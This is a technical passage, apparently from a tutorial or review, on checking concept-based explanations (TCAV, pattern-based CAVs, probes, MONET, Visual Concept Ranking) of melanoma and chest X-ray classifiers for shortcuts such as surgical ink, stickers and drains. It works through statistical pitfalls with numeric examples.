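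Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the labels that mark which images contain the concept, fit a CAV to the shuffled labels, and repeat this *N* times:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's}}{N}$$

Suppose the ruler CAVs have a mean score of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05 over 30 runs. This mean is 33 standard errors from 0.5, so a t-test would find the difference highly significant. But if 60 of 500 shuffled CAVs score at least 0.80 or at most 0.20, *p* is 0.12, and the ruler score could easily be due to chance.

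With the permutation test, 5% of the irrelevant colour results and 13% of the texture results were significant, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But Pfau and colleagues chose the irrelevant concepts by intuition, and a network might really use colour to recognise aprons. They also changed how they measured sensitivity, so the new test may not account for all of the improvement.

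Kim and colleagues corrected for two tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. An analyst who tests 20 concepts in five layers must correct for 100 tests, which lowers her threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, so she needs at least 2,000 shuffles to reach that threshold. Because the correction is strict, she should describe a concept that fails the test as unproven rather than irrelevant.

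### Disagreement between layers

A CAV that passes this comparison represents something other than noise, but its score may apply to only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues show that CAVs for the same concept in different layers almost never have equivalent effects on the network.

The non-linear functions between layers cause this. Suppose a step along a CAV raises a neuron's input by 1, and the neuron outputs zero for any negative input. If the input was 2, the output rises from 2 to 3, but if it was −3, the output stays at zero, so no single step in the next layer can reproduce both results.

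Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. Its classes are combinations such as "solid red squares", so the researchers know which concepts an accurate network has to use. For that class, the TCAV score for crosses indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, even though the linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers.

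They measure agreement with a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \lvert 2q - 1 \rvert$$

where *q* is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the null score. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. Four layers against one gives 0.6. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on everyday photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of combinations of concept and class, but 23% and 14% scored 0.5 or less.

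Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs in several layers. They leave out any layer followed only by linear steps, because the gradient there is the same for every image and each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. They suspect that different layers represent different parts of a concept, so disagreement between layers is not always a mistake. The analyst should still choose the layers beforehand and report the results from all of them, so that she can't pick the layer that supports the conclusion she expected.

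### Entangled concepts

A CAV can also represent two concepts at once. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and tested it by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were unrelated. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles and no other shapes were red.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive cosine similarity in the first version and a small positive one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

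Even the small similarity was enough to produce a misleading TCAV score. Colour should not matter for the class "striped triangles", but in the second version "red" had a high score along with "striped" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. The example images apparently followed the same rule as the training images, so they may have caused some of the entanglement.

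CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. A CAV for "red" therefore also means "not blue" and "not green". In a mole classifier, a CAV for a regular pigment network might likewise partly mean "not an irregular network".

To check for entanglement, the analyst calculates the similarity of every pair of CAVs and compares the results with medical knowledge. The CAVs for regular and irregular streaks, for example, should be dissimilar. If the CAV for a clinical concept is very similar to the CAV for an incidental one, such as ink, she can't tell which concept produced the score.

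### Position in the image

Some CAVs represent a concept only in one part of the image. In a convolutional network, the analyst can check this by undoing the flattening described earlier, so that each weight in the CAV returns to its place in the grid. She then measures the length of the CAV at each position:

$$\text{norm}(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{ijd}^2}$$

where *i* and *j* give the position and *d* runs through the stacked grids. A layer with 1,000 grids of 14 by 14 would give a map of 196 values. Positions with values near zero hardly affect the TCAV score.

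When Nicolson and colleagues fitted a CAV to images with red shapes only on the left, the map had high values on the left and low values on the right. When the shapes could appear anywhere, the average map was even. An even average can include individual CAVs that favour one side, because such differences cancel out over several fits.

A CAV's dependence on position may reflect a real property of the classifier. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ from those of random CAVs. In a chest X-ray classifier, the same comparison could show whether it responds to drains on both sides of the chest. If the CAV depends on position only because the example images show the concept in a limited range of positions, more varied examples may correct it.

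The map is not available if the analyst has averaged each grid into one number, and Nicolson and colleagues could not produce it for transformers, another common type of network.

### The checks applied to a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their advice to a network that was trained on ISIC2019 to detect melanoma and had an AUC of 0.91. They took 12 clinical concepts from derm7pt and labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand.

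The linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random lesion images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were ones experts had labelled as lacking the concept. The classifiers for the three incidental concepts were 80–90% accurate.

Irregular and atypical features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed between layers. However, the more accurate set of CAVs failed the similarity check. The CAV for regular blood vessels had positive similarity only with the one for irregular blood vessels (0.11), which is supposed to be its opposite.

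Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels are similar because both were fitted against the same comparison images. Those images contain no vessels, so both CAVs may partly represent the presence of vessels. Fitting a CAV on images of irregular vessels directly against images of regular ones might have isolated the difference. They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores matched medical knowledge.

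The incidental concepts were more useful, but the evidence was still weak. The map for dark corners correctly highlighted the corners in earlier layers, but the map for dark borders had high values mainly along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made all three incidental CAVs more accurate and more of their scores significant, but it hardly changed the map for dark borders. The classifier appeared to be sensitive to dark corners, though the scores varied widely between fits. For rulers, the scores indicated a positive influence on melanoma in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. The CAVs for those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the researchers had no reason to prefer either and drew no conclusion about rulers.

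### Distracting features and pattern-based CAVs

A CAV can point the wrong way even if it perfectly separates images with the concept from images without it. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the fitting procedure. The linear classifier used to fit the CAV chooses the weights that best separate the two groups, which can include weights that cancel out unrelated variation.

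In a hypothetical layer with two neurons, streaks add 1 to the first number in the activation, so the true direction for streaks is (1, 0). Brightness adds equal amounts to both numbers.

| Brightness | Without streaks | With streaks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Medium | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| High | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of brightness and gives 0 for every mole without streaks and 1 for every mole with them. A linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups therefore has the CAV (0.71, −0.71). The classifier is perfectly accurate, but its CAV is 45 degrees away from the true direction.

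Suppose the melanoma output depends only on the second number, so its gradient is (0, 1). Streaks do not change the second number, so the output's true sensitivity to them is 0. But the sensitivity along the fitted CAV is −0.71 for every mole, so the TCAV score is 0. The analyst would report that streaks always count against melanoma, although they have no effect. Neither the CAV's accuracy nor a comparison with random images would necessarily reveal the mistake.

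Pahde and colleagues instead look for the direction that best describes how the activation changes with the concept:

$$v_C = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

Here *a* is the activation, *t* is the concept label, cov is the covariance of *t* with each number in *a*, and var is the variance of *t*. When the labels are either "present" or "absent", this pattern-based CAV points along the difference between the two groups' average activations, the same direction that *ConEx* uses. The averages in the table are (1, 1) and (2, 1), so their difference is (1, 0), the correct direction.

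To test the method on real networks, the researchers added features whose true direction they could measure. They put a printed timestamp on 1% of the melanomas in ISIC2019 and, in another collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group. They also used artificial images of birds. For all three collections, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than fitted ones in all 13 convolutional layers of one type of network, though the fitted CAVs were better at separating images with the feature from those without it.

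This also affected the TCAV scores. Each class of bird differed from the others in one body part, so an accurate network had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible in all three networks tested. In two of the networks, the fitted CAVs understated the dependence on that part, and for some images of wings they gave the wrong sign.

Pahde and colleagues advise choosing the method to suit the task. A fitted CAV is better for a presence score, and a pattern-based one is better for sensitivity. An analyst can compute both and look for large differences between them.

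A pattern-based CAV still fails if brightness and streaks are correlated. If the analyst uses only the first two moles without streaks and the last two with streaks, the difference between the averages is (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the true direction. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the two groups happens to find the true direction, (1, 0), on these four images. Whichever method she uses, the analyst therefore needs examples in which brightness and streaks vary independently.

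### Different images, different explanations

All the checks so far use one set of example images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of how much the choice of images matters. They took one network for recognising everyday scenes and explained it twice, first with images from the ADE20k dataset and then with images from Pascal.

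For 32 concepts that appeared in both ADE20k and Pascal, the linear classifiers used to find the CAVs worked well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1, close to that of two unrelated directions. A simpler method, which predicted the network's output from labelled concepts, also gave different explanations with the two datasets. For example, chairs were important for recognising a legislative chamber with ADE20k but not with Pascal.

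Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the classifier's training data. Two fitted CAVs can cancel out different distractions and still detect the same concept, so low similarity between their directions does not prove that their TCAV scores differ. The analyst should compare the scores as well as the directions.

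Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, which were all harder to recognise than a bathroom. If a network can't reliably detect a concept, it probably didn't use that concept to reach its answer. The researchers measured this on activations from a separate network, so the result is only a warning sign about the network they were explaining.

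A later study of skin lesions found much more stable results. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) trained 48 classifiers, using 16 network designs on each of three collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). They fitted CAVs for eight concepts on derm7pt and calculated TCAV scores for every classifier on all three collections.

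Schwinghammer and colleagues averaged the scores of concepts that point to the same diagnosis, reversing some so that 1 always meant the expected result. The typical classifier's average differed by 0.022 between collections. The largest difference for a single classifier was 0.238, and the three largest all came from classifiers trained on HAM10000. They conclude that analysts can use TCAV on new collections without extra effort.

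Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the images that define the concepts. Schwinghammer and colleagues kept those fixed and changed the probe set, so their result does not show that concept images from a different source would produce the same scores.

Averaging may also have hidden changes in single concepts. If the score for irregular streaks rose from 0.6 to 0.8 and the score for a blue-whitish veil fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the average would stay at 0.75. The choice of layer could also have kept the score stable. The researchers used a layer just after the last convolutional one. If few non-linear steps follow that layer, the gradient changes little from image to image, and the TCAV score will be stable on almost any collection. A stable score therefore does not mean the classifier works well on new patients.

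An analyst can separate the effects of the probe set and the concept images by changing first one and then the other. She should report the difference for every concept after each change.

### What a probe can show about use

A linear probe is a simple classifier, like the one that produces a CAV, fitted to the activations of a trained network. The network may not use information that the probe detects, and the activations may contain information that the probe misses.

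In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for shortcuts in MedCLIP, an image-text model for chest X-rays. They left its image network unchanged and fitted 17 probes at successive depths to predict diseases rather than drains or scanners. They then compared the results for X-rays with and without drains, and for X-rays from two makes of scanner.

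The final probe had an AUC of 0.839 for collapsed lung on the NIH-CXR14 collection. The AUC was 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier result with a much larger gap, in which another network scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

Pedersen and colleagues also measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Confidence stayed low until the 13th of the network's 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for X-rays of a collapsed lung. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher if there was a drain. Earlier experiments had shown that artificial shortcuts in one spot, such as a red square, emerge late in a network, and Pedersen and colleagues see the same pattern here.

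However, confidence rose late for collapsed lungs both with and without drains, so the network might just need many layers to recognise the disease. Also, the probes were trained on NIH-CXR14, where drains and collapsed lungs often occur together, so any shortcut could be in the probes rather than in MedCLIP's predictions.

Label errors weaken the comparison further. A program had labelled the drains in X-rays without a collapsed lung, and it marked a drain in 46% of those in the test set, which seems high. The researchers inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the program had labelled "no drain".

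On PadChest, a second collection, confidence that a lung had collapsed rose in early layers. This might reflect scanner noise, which is spread across the whole image. But the test set had only 82 positive cases, four of them from one make of scanner, and that scanner's images also had an "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't tell which kind of shortcut is involved.

The study shows where a probe could predict the disease from MedCLIP's activations and gives reasons to suspect shortcuts. To establish that a classifier uses drains, the analyst would have to remove them and measure the change in its output, as the next section describes.

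### Small changes to the image

The last check before drawing conclusions is whether the explanation survives changes that should not matter. The analyst might shift the image by a few pixels, compress it slightly or alter its brightness, then recalculate the concept sensitivities:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert s_i' - s_i \rvert$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the sensitivities for image *i* before and after the change, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original sensitivities across the probe set. An average change of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an instability of 0.1, which is small. An instability of 1 would mean that a trivial change shifts the sensitivity by about as much as it usually differs between two patients.

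The analyst should record the classifier's output along with the concept sensitivity. If the melanoma output stays at 0.81 but the sensitivity to streaks falls from +0.10 to −0.10, the explanation is unstable. If the output also drops to 0.40, the explanation may correctly describe an unstable classifier.

A summary can also stay the same while the explanations for individual images change. If sensitivity changes from positive to negative in 10% of the images and from negative to positive in another 10%, the TCAV score stays the same. The share of images in which sensitivity changes sign measures this instability.

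Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (*ConceptSMILE*, 2026) developed a broader test and tried it on photographs of the retina. Their program alters regions of an image and records how each concept's score changes. The concepts included lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The program then trains a second model to predict the score changes from which regions were altered, giving more weight to altered images that resemble the original.

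One study compared concepts from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from an image-text model. MedSAM was better at locating the concepts, and the second model predicted its responses well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The image-text model was more stable under some image artefacts, and its explanations for blood vessels matched its actual behaviour more closely. Neither system was best on every measure, so the analyst needs to test each concept separately.

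A high $R^2$ in this test means that the concept scores respond predictably to changes in the image, but not that the concepts are correct or that a diagnostic classifier uses them. Stability alone is also weak evidence, because a detector that gives every image the same score is stable. The analyst should therefore also cover the concept in some images and check that its presence score falls.

The table lists the checks in order. A summary that passes all of them can still miss faults in the classifier, such as reliance on a feature that nobody included as a concept.

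| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random images or shuffled labels | The concept's score lies outside nearly all the random scores, after correction for the number of tests | Many random CAVs score as high or as low |
| Several layers | Scores lie on the same side of the null score | The direction changes from layer to layer |
| Similarity between CAVs | Related concepts are similar and opposites are not | A clinical concept closely resembles its opposite or an incidental feature |
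| Map of the CAV by position | High values where the feature can occur | High values on one side or edge only because the examples favour it |
| Fitted and pattern-based CAVs | Similar sensitivities | The sign changes with the method |
| New concept images, then a new probe set | Small differences for each concept | A large change, or opposite changes that cancel out in an average |
| Linear probe, followed by an intervention | The probe detects the feature, and removing it changes the output | A claim about use based on the probe alone |
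| Small changes to the image | The output and the explanation stay nearly the same | The explanation changes but the output does not |

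## Looking for failure modes with concepts named in advance

An analyst who suspects that ink misleads a melanoma classifier can check whether ink is more common in the images it misclassified, or measure whether ink changes its output. Comparing errors requires only images, correct diagnoses and the classifier's predictions, but the analyst may blame a feature that merely tends to appear in difficult cases. Measuring the change in output tests the feature's effect more directly, but it often requires access to the network, and a feature that affects the output does not always cause errors.

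There is good reason to suspect that surgical ink causes errors in melanoma classifiers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which surgical skin markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores. The network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it classified as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

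### How MONET labels skin images

To compare errors with correct answers, the analyst needs concept labels for thousands of images. MONET (medical concept retriever), an image-text model from the University of Washington and Stanford University, produces these labels for skin diseases. Its developers further trained CLIP, OpenAI's general image-text model, on 105,550 skin images paired with text. About half the images came from open-access medical articles and the rest from 55 textbooks. MONET calculates presence scores much as ConceptCLIP does.

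In the preprint, the developers tested these scores on 1,645 ordinary photographs of skin with expert labels from SkinCon. They kept the 21 concepts that had at least 30 positive examples. MONET's average AUC was 0.766, while CLIP and a conventional network trained on the expert labels both averaged 0.692.

According to the preprint, MONET outperformed models trained on expert labels. Descriptions accompanying the published paper are more cautious. suinleelab's *MONET*, the project's code page, describes MONET as competitive with those models. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes its accuracy as comparable to theirs and notes that they were trained on only small labelled datasets.

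The AUC of 0.766 also applies only to ordinary photographs, whereas the main MONET audits used magnified images of moles. For those, two dermatologists checked the highest-scoring images and confirmed, for example, that the top images for redness were red. This shows that the top of the ranking is sensible, but not how many red images MONET missed.

### Comparing malignant and benign images

MONET's developers first used it to look for possible shortcuts in a dataset. They averaged the image lists (the numbers that MONET's image network produces) for each of two groups and compared the difference with the description of each concept:

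$$D_C = t_C \cdot (m_+ - m_-)$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two averages and $t_C$ is the list for the description of concept *C*. Since every list has unit length before averaging, $D_C$ is the average cosine similarity in the first group minus the average in the second. A positive value means the concept fits the first group better.

The developers compared 10,091 malignant with 61,151 benign images from the ISIC archive. The concepts most associated with malignant images were ulcers, erosions, a warty surface, and pinkish and blue colouring. Several of these are recognised signs of skin cancer. The concept most associated with benign images was an orange sticker, which dermatologists place beside a lesion to mark it. The Allen School reports a likely explanation from MONET's lead author, Chanwoo Kim, who said doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign.

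A network trained on these images could learn that a sticker means "benign" and then miss a melanoma with a sticker beside it. But the comparison did not involve a classifier, so it shows only which shortcuts a network could learn from the data.

The same formula can compare hospitals. Redness was associated with malignancy in images from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona and with benign lesions in images from the Medical University of Vienna. The developers also cite as evidence that the 1,000 reddest Barcelona images were mostly malignant and the 1,000 reddest Vienna images mostly benign. This adds little, because about 50% of the Barcelona images were malignant, compared with 18% of the Vienna images, so almost any 1,000 Vienna images would be mostly benign. The difference in $D_C$ is better evidence because it compares malignant and benign images within each hospital.

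### Finding concepts that go with errors

To examine a classifier's mistakes, MONET's developers added a second procedure:

1. Group the test images by appearance, using the activations of a separate network trained on everyday photographs.
2. Calculate the classifier's accuracy in each group, and mark the groups that fall below its overall accuracy.
3. Pair each of these weak groups with the most similar group in which accuracy is above the overall figure.
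4. Rank the concepts by how much more strongly they appear in the weak group, and drop those with an average presence score below 0.5.

Pairing similar groups is a sensible precaution. Comparing a weak group with all the other images would turn up every feature that makes those lesions look different, and most of those features would be unrelated to the errors.

The developers tested the procedure on classifiers with a planted fault. In the training images, a concept such as crust appeared in all 500 malignant lesions and none of the 500 benign ones. They reversed this in the test images, and the average AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.458, so the classifiers had learned the shortcut. Over 100 runs with five different concepts, MONET ranked the planted concept first in at least one weak group in 59% of runs, and in the top three in 89%. When CLIP supplied the concept scores instead, the figures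 were 27% and 66%.

The 89% success rate is weak evidence on its own because chance alone could produce a high rate. Each run had about 20 weak groups, and on average two concepts counted as correct, because planting one sometimes created a link with another. If each of the 20 groups listed three concepts at random from a list of 48, at least one group would include a correct concept about 93% of the time. With one random concept per group, the figure would be 57%. Real lists repeat one another, which may be why CLIP scored lower than random lists would. MONET's advantage over CLIP is therefore more informative than its own success rate. An analyst who reads all 20 lists would also have to sort through many false leads.

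In a more realistic test, the developers trained a classifier on the Vienna images and tested it on those from Barcelona. Its AUC was 0.885 on held-out Vienna images and 0.707 on the Barcelona images. Several of the weak groups had concepts related to redness, and in one of them the classifier labelled 55 of 74 malignant lesions benign. A classifier trained in Barcelona made the opposite mistake in Vienna. Its worst group there was pink and red, and it labelled 103 of 197 benign lesions malignant.

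Both results are consistent with each classifier having learned its own hospital's link between redness and diagnosis. However, Vienna also had far fewer malignant images, so a classifier trained there might classify too many Barcelona lesions as benign, whatever their colour. To separate these explanations, the analyst could compare red malignant lesions with other malignant lesions from the same hospital, or change the redness of the images and measure how the output changes.

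### Ink that goes with errors but does not cause them

Comparing error rates can be badly misleading, as this invented example shows. A classifier is run on 1,000 lesions, 200 of which have ink on the skin. It misclassifies 41 of the lesions with ink (20.5%) and 43 of the 800 without (5.4%). Because the error rate is almost four times as high with ink, an audit based on association would put ink at the top of its list.

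But doctors often mark a lesion with ink before a biopsy, and they tend to biopsy the lesions that are hard to judge. Suppose 150 of the inked lesions are hard to judge, and only 50 of the others.

| Lesions | Misread with ink | Misread without ink | Error rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 39 of 150 | 13 of 50 | 26% |
| Easy | 2 of 50 | 30 of 750 | 4% |

Once the analyst compares lesions of equal difficulty, ink makes no difference to the error rate. She can express this as an adjusted difference:

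$$\text{adjusted difference} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\big[e(\text{ink}, g) - e(\text{no ink}, g)\big]$$

where *g* is the level of difficulty, $n_g$ is the number of lesions at that level and *e* is the error rate. In this example, the adjusted difference is 0.2 × (0.26 − 0.26) + 0.8 × (0.04 − 0.04), which is zero. The unadjusted difference was about 15 percentage points. If ink has no effect on the classifier, a hospital that cleaned it from every image would still have all 84 errors.

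The adjustment works only if the analyst has recorded what makes a lesion hard to classify. She might measure difficulty by how much dermatologists disagree, but few image collections include this. Difficulty may also depend on the patient's age, the body site or blur in the photograph, so she would need to record those too. Even if the error rates with and without ink are equal, that doesn't prove the classifier ignores ink.

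Suppose another classifier calls every inked lesion a melanoma, and 90 of 100 inked lesions are melanomas. Its error rate on inked lesions is then 10%. If it also misclassifies 10% of the lesions without ink, the audit will show no link between ink and errors, even though the classifier used ink to decide all 100 cases. The analyst can see the fault only by checking melanomas and benign lesions separately, because the classifier got all ten benign inked lesions wrong. At a clinic that inked every lesion, it could not distinguish benign lesions from melanomas.

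### How Visual Concept Ranking works

Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), a method from February 2026, measures how strongly each concept affects a model's output. Its developers applied it to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct and OpenFlamingo-4B, two large multimodal models that accept images and text together and produce text.

A model of this kind has no built-in melanoma score. The developers gave it a skin image and the start of a sentence about whether the lesion was benign or malignant, then calculated how likely it was to continue with the word "malignant":

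$$L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

The model may divide a word into *T* pieces, written $w_1$ to $w_T$, and it gives each piece a probability based on the image *x*, the prompt and the pieces before it. Dividing by *T* keeps long words from scoring lower just because they have more pieces. The rest of the method builds on familiar parts:

1. A separate image-text model, OpenCLIP, gives every image *i* in the probe set a similarity score $Y_{ik}$ for every concept *k*. The list of concepts can be very long, because each one is just a word.
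2. The analyst runs the same images through the multimodal model and records the activation $a_i$ at one layer.
3. For each concept, linear regression finds the CAV $v_k$ that best predicts the similarity scores from the activations, so that $v_k \cdot a_i \approx Y_{ik}$. This is a regression concept vector, with similarity scores in place of measurements such as nuclear area.
4. The analyst computes the concept sensitivity of *L* for each image, averages over the *n* images in the probe set, and multiplies by a weight $w_k$ that reflects how much the concept varies across them:

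$$S_k = \frac{w_k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_k \cdot \nabla L(x_i)$$

5. She repeats the calculation on resampled probe sets and keeps the concepts whose average $S_k$ differs significantly from zero, after correcting for the number of concepts tested.

A positive $S_k$ means that more of the concept would make the classifier more likely to answer "malignant". Because $S_k$ is a signed mean, opposite effects in different patients can cancel out.

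The significance test in the last step can't show that a CAV matches its name, because the same image-text model supplies the labels for every resample.

With 328 skin images, ranking 500 to 20,000 concepts took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card. The largest list took only eight seconds longer than the smallest, because most of the time is spent running the images through the model. An analyst can therefore use thousands of ordinary English words instead of deciding beforehand which features might matter, though at least one word must still come close to describing the fault.

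### Tests on planted features

VCR's developers tested it on drawings of simple shapes, using eight pairs of features such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. For each pair, they trained a multimodal model on 400 images to label drawings "positive" or "negative", and varied how closely each feature correlated with the label.

They then measured the true effect of each feature on 200 test drawings, 50 for each combination of the two features:

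$$\text{effect} = \text{average } P(\text{positive}) \text{ with the feature} - \text{average } P(\text{positive}) \text{ without it}$$

Because the test set was balanced, one feature's effect could not be wrongly attributed to the feature paired with it. Across 800 measurements, the correlation between the VCR scores and the true effects was 0.53, so the scores accounted for about 28% of the variation in the effects. VCR can therefore suggest which concepts to examine, but it gives only a rough idea of how strong their effects are.

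VCR failed on both pairs that depended on position (left or right, and top or bottom). In medical images, it might therefore have trouble with a side marker in the corner of an X-ray, or with a fault that occurs only when a lesion lies near the edge. Its developers recommend saliency maps for such features.

The benchmark was also easier for VCR than a real audit would be. For hollow and filled shapes, the names "empty" and "filled" were not significant, so the developers looked at the top-ranked words and used "loops" and "spots" instead. They also replaced "striped" and "solid" with "bars" and "cube". They could do this because they knew what they had drawn. An analyst who found "loops" at the top of her list for a skin classifier would have to work out what it meant from the images.

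For comparison, the developers calculated the correlation between the OpenCLIP similarity scores and the model's outputs, without using the model's gradients. This correlation matched the true effects slightly better than VCR did. The training and test images were similar, so features that correlated with the output were usually the ones the model had learned. The correlation also avoided the noise of fitting a CAV on a few hundred images.

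The result changed when the developers reversed a correlation between the training set and the probe set. In training, one feature appeared in every positive image and no negative ones. A second feature appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones, so it should have counted against a positive answer. In the probe set, the second feature appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. VCR got the direction of the effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the association-based score.

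The 18% is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the probe set biased the association-based score toward the wrong answer. The model gave high outputs to positive images, and most of those images now contained the second feature, so the score wrongly indicated that the feature raised the output. The same error could occur with a mole classifier if redness were associated with benign moles at the hospital that trained it and with malignant moles at the hospital that audited it.

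The 92% also needs some caution because the developers left out the two pairs that depended on position, which VCR had already failed to detect, and took the expected direction from the training data. A model that relied entirely on the first feature might have ignored the second, and then neither direction would be correct.

### Ink, faces and scalps

The next analysis with VCR used photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection of 656 lesions with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. The photographs cover the full Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest skin, to type VI, the darkest.

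OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct showed unexpected differences in accuracy between lighter and darker skin when the prompt included example images with their diagnoses. To look for an explanation, the developers ran VCR separately for lighter skin (types I–II) and darker skin (types V–VI), with and without the examples. In every case except lighter skin with examples, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both significantly raised the probability of "malignant".

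Purpura and petechiae are patches and dots of bleeding under the skin. When the developers looked at the images that scored highest for this concept, they found blue and purple ink. The highest-scoring images for "tattoo" also showed ink. The model was apparently responding to ink that reflected a doctor's suspicion, rather than to a sign of disease. If the developers had trusted the label, they might have reported that the model treats bleeding under the skin as a sign of cancer, and doctors could have discussed that as a medical mistake.

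The concepts were different for OpenFlamingo-4B. "Collar", "neck" and "teeth" lowered the probability of "malignant", and the images associated with them showed faces and necks. "Hair" also lowered it, but its highest-scoring images were mostly scalps. A body site covers much of the picture, so it would be hard to identify from a saliency map.

The developers also tried VCR on 400 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, half of them normal. Using a list of about 10,000 English words, they found "wiring" among the top concepts for an abnormal X-ray. The images associated with it showed pacemaker leads, heart-monitor cables and similar devices. This again suggests a shortcut, but the developers did not edit any X-rays to check.

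### Testing a suspicion by editing the image

The VCR results for ink led to the prediction that adding ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt contained examples, but on lighter skin only when the prompt contained none. To test this, the developers used Gemini 3, Google's multimodal model, to create pictures of plain skin, and a short program to add four purple dots at random positions. The results matched the prediction.

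| Skin type | Effect of ink without example images | Effect of ink with example images |
|---|---|---|
| I–II (lighter) | Raises the output | Little effect |
| V–VI (darker) | Raises the output | Raises the output |

This result is strong support for VCR, because the developers could easily have been wrong about one of the four cases. The result also shows that a shortcut in a multimodal model can appear or disappear depending on the prompt. The developers suggest that the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin types. They could test this by replacing the inked examples with clean ones. They have not shown that ink explains the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which would require removing the ink from real test images and remeasuring accuracy.

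For OpenFlamingo-4B, the developers compared generated pictures of plain skin with ones of faces and scalps, using only lighter skin. The model gave "malignant" a significantly lower probability for both faces and scalps. The developers conclude that the model gives lower scores to lesions on these parts of the body, but the pictures contained no lesions, so the experiment only shows how the background changes the output when there is nothing to diagnose. With a real melanoma of the scalp, the lesion might affect the output more than the background does, or the model might miss it. Testing this would require pictures with lesions.

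The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because the developers made ten altered copies of each picture by rotating, shifting and cropping it. All these experiments used OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, so newer models may not have the same shortcuts.

Painting dots on an image is simple enough that little else changes. More complicated edits need additional controls, because the editing itself can affect the output. *Peel, Don't Whack*, a study of everyday photographs, found that merely redrawing an image with a generative model shifted the classifier's scores. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) therefore compares each edit with control edits made by the same editor. For an ink experiment, the analyst could calculate

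$$\text{effect of ink} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i^{\text{ink}}) - h(x_i^{\text{control}})\big]$$

where *h* is the melanoma output and $x_i^{\text{control}}$ is the same image with skin-coloured dots in the same places. If ink raises the average output from 0.30 to 0.42 and the skin-coloured dots raise it to 0.37, only 0.05 of the increase comes from the ink's colour. The other 0.07 comes from having dots drawn on the image at all.

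She also has to check that the edit changed only what she intended. In one test on celebrity photographs, *Peel, Don't Whack* reports a significant effect for whether the picture showed a man. But 11 of the 33 edits had also changed the hair colour or turned the subject into a different person, so the researchers rejected the result.

### Editing the clinical signs themselves

A regression structure is hard to paint convincingly onto an image of a mole, so Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step, on the ISIC 2020 collection. The model's inputs include a number for each of seven dermoscopic concepts. They raised one of these numbers from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the initial noise the same, and measured the change in a classifier's raw melanoma score.

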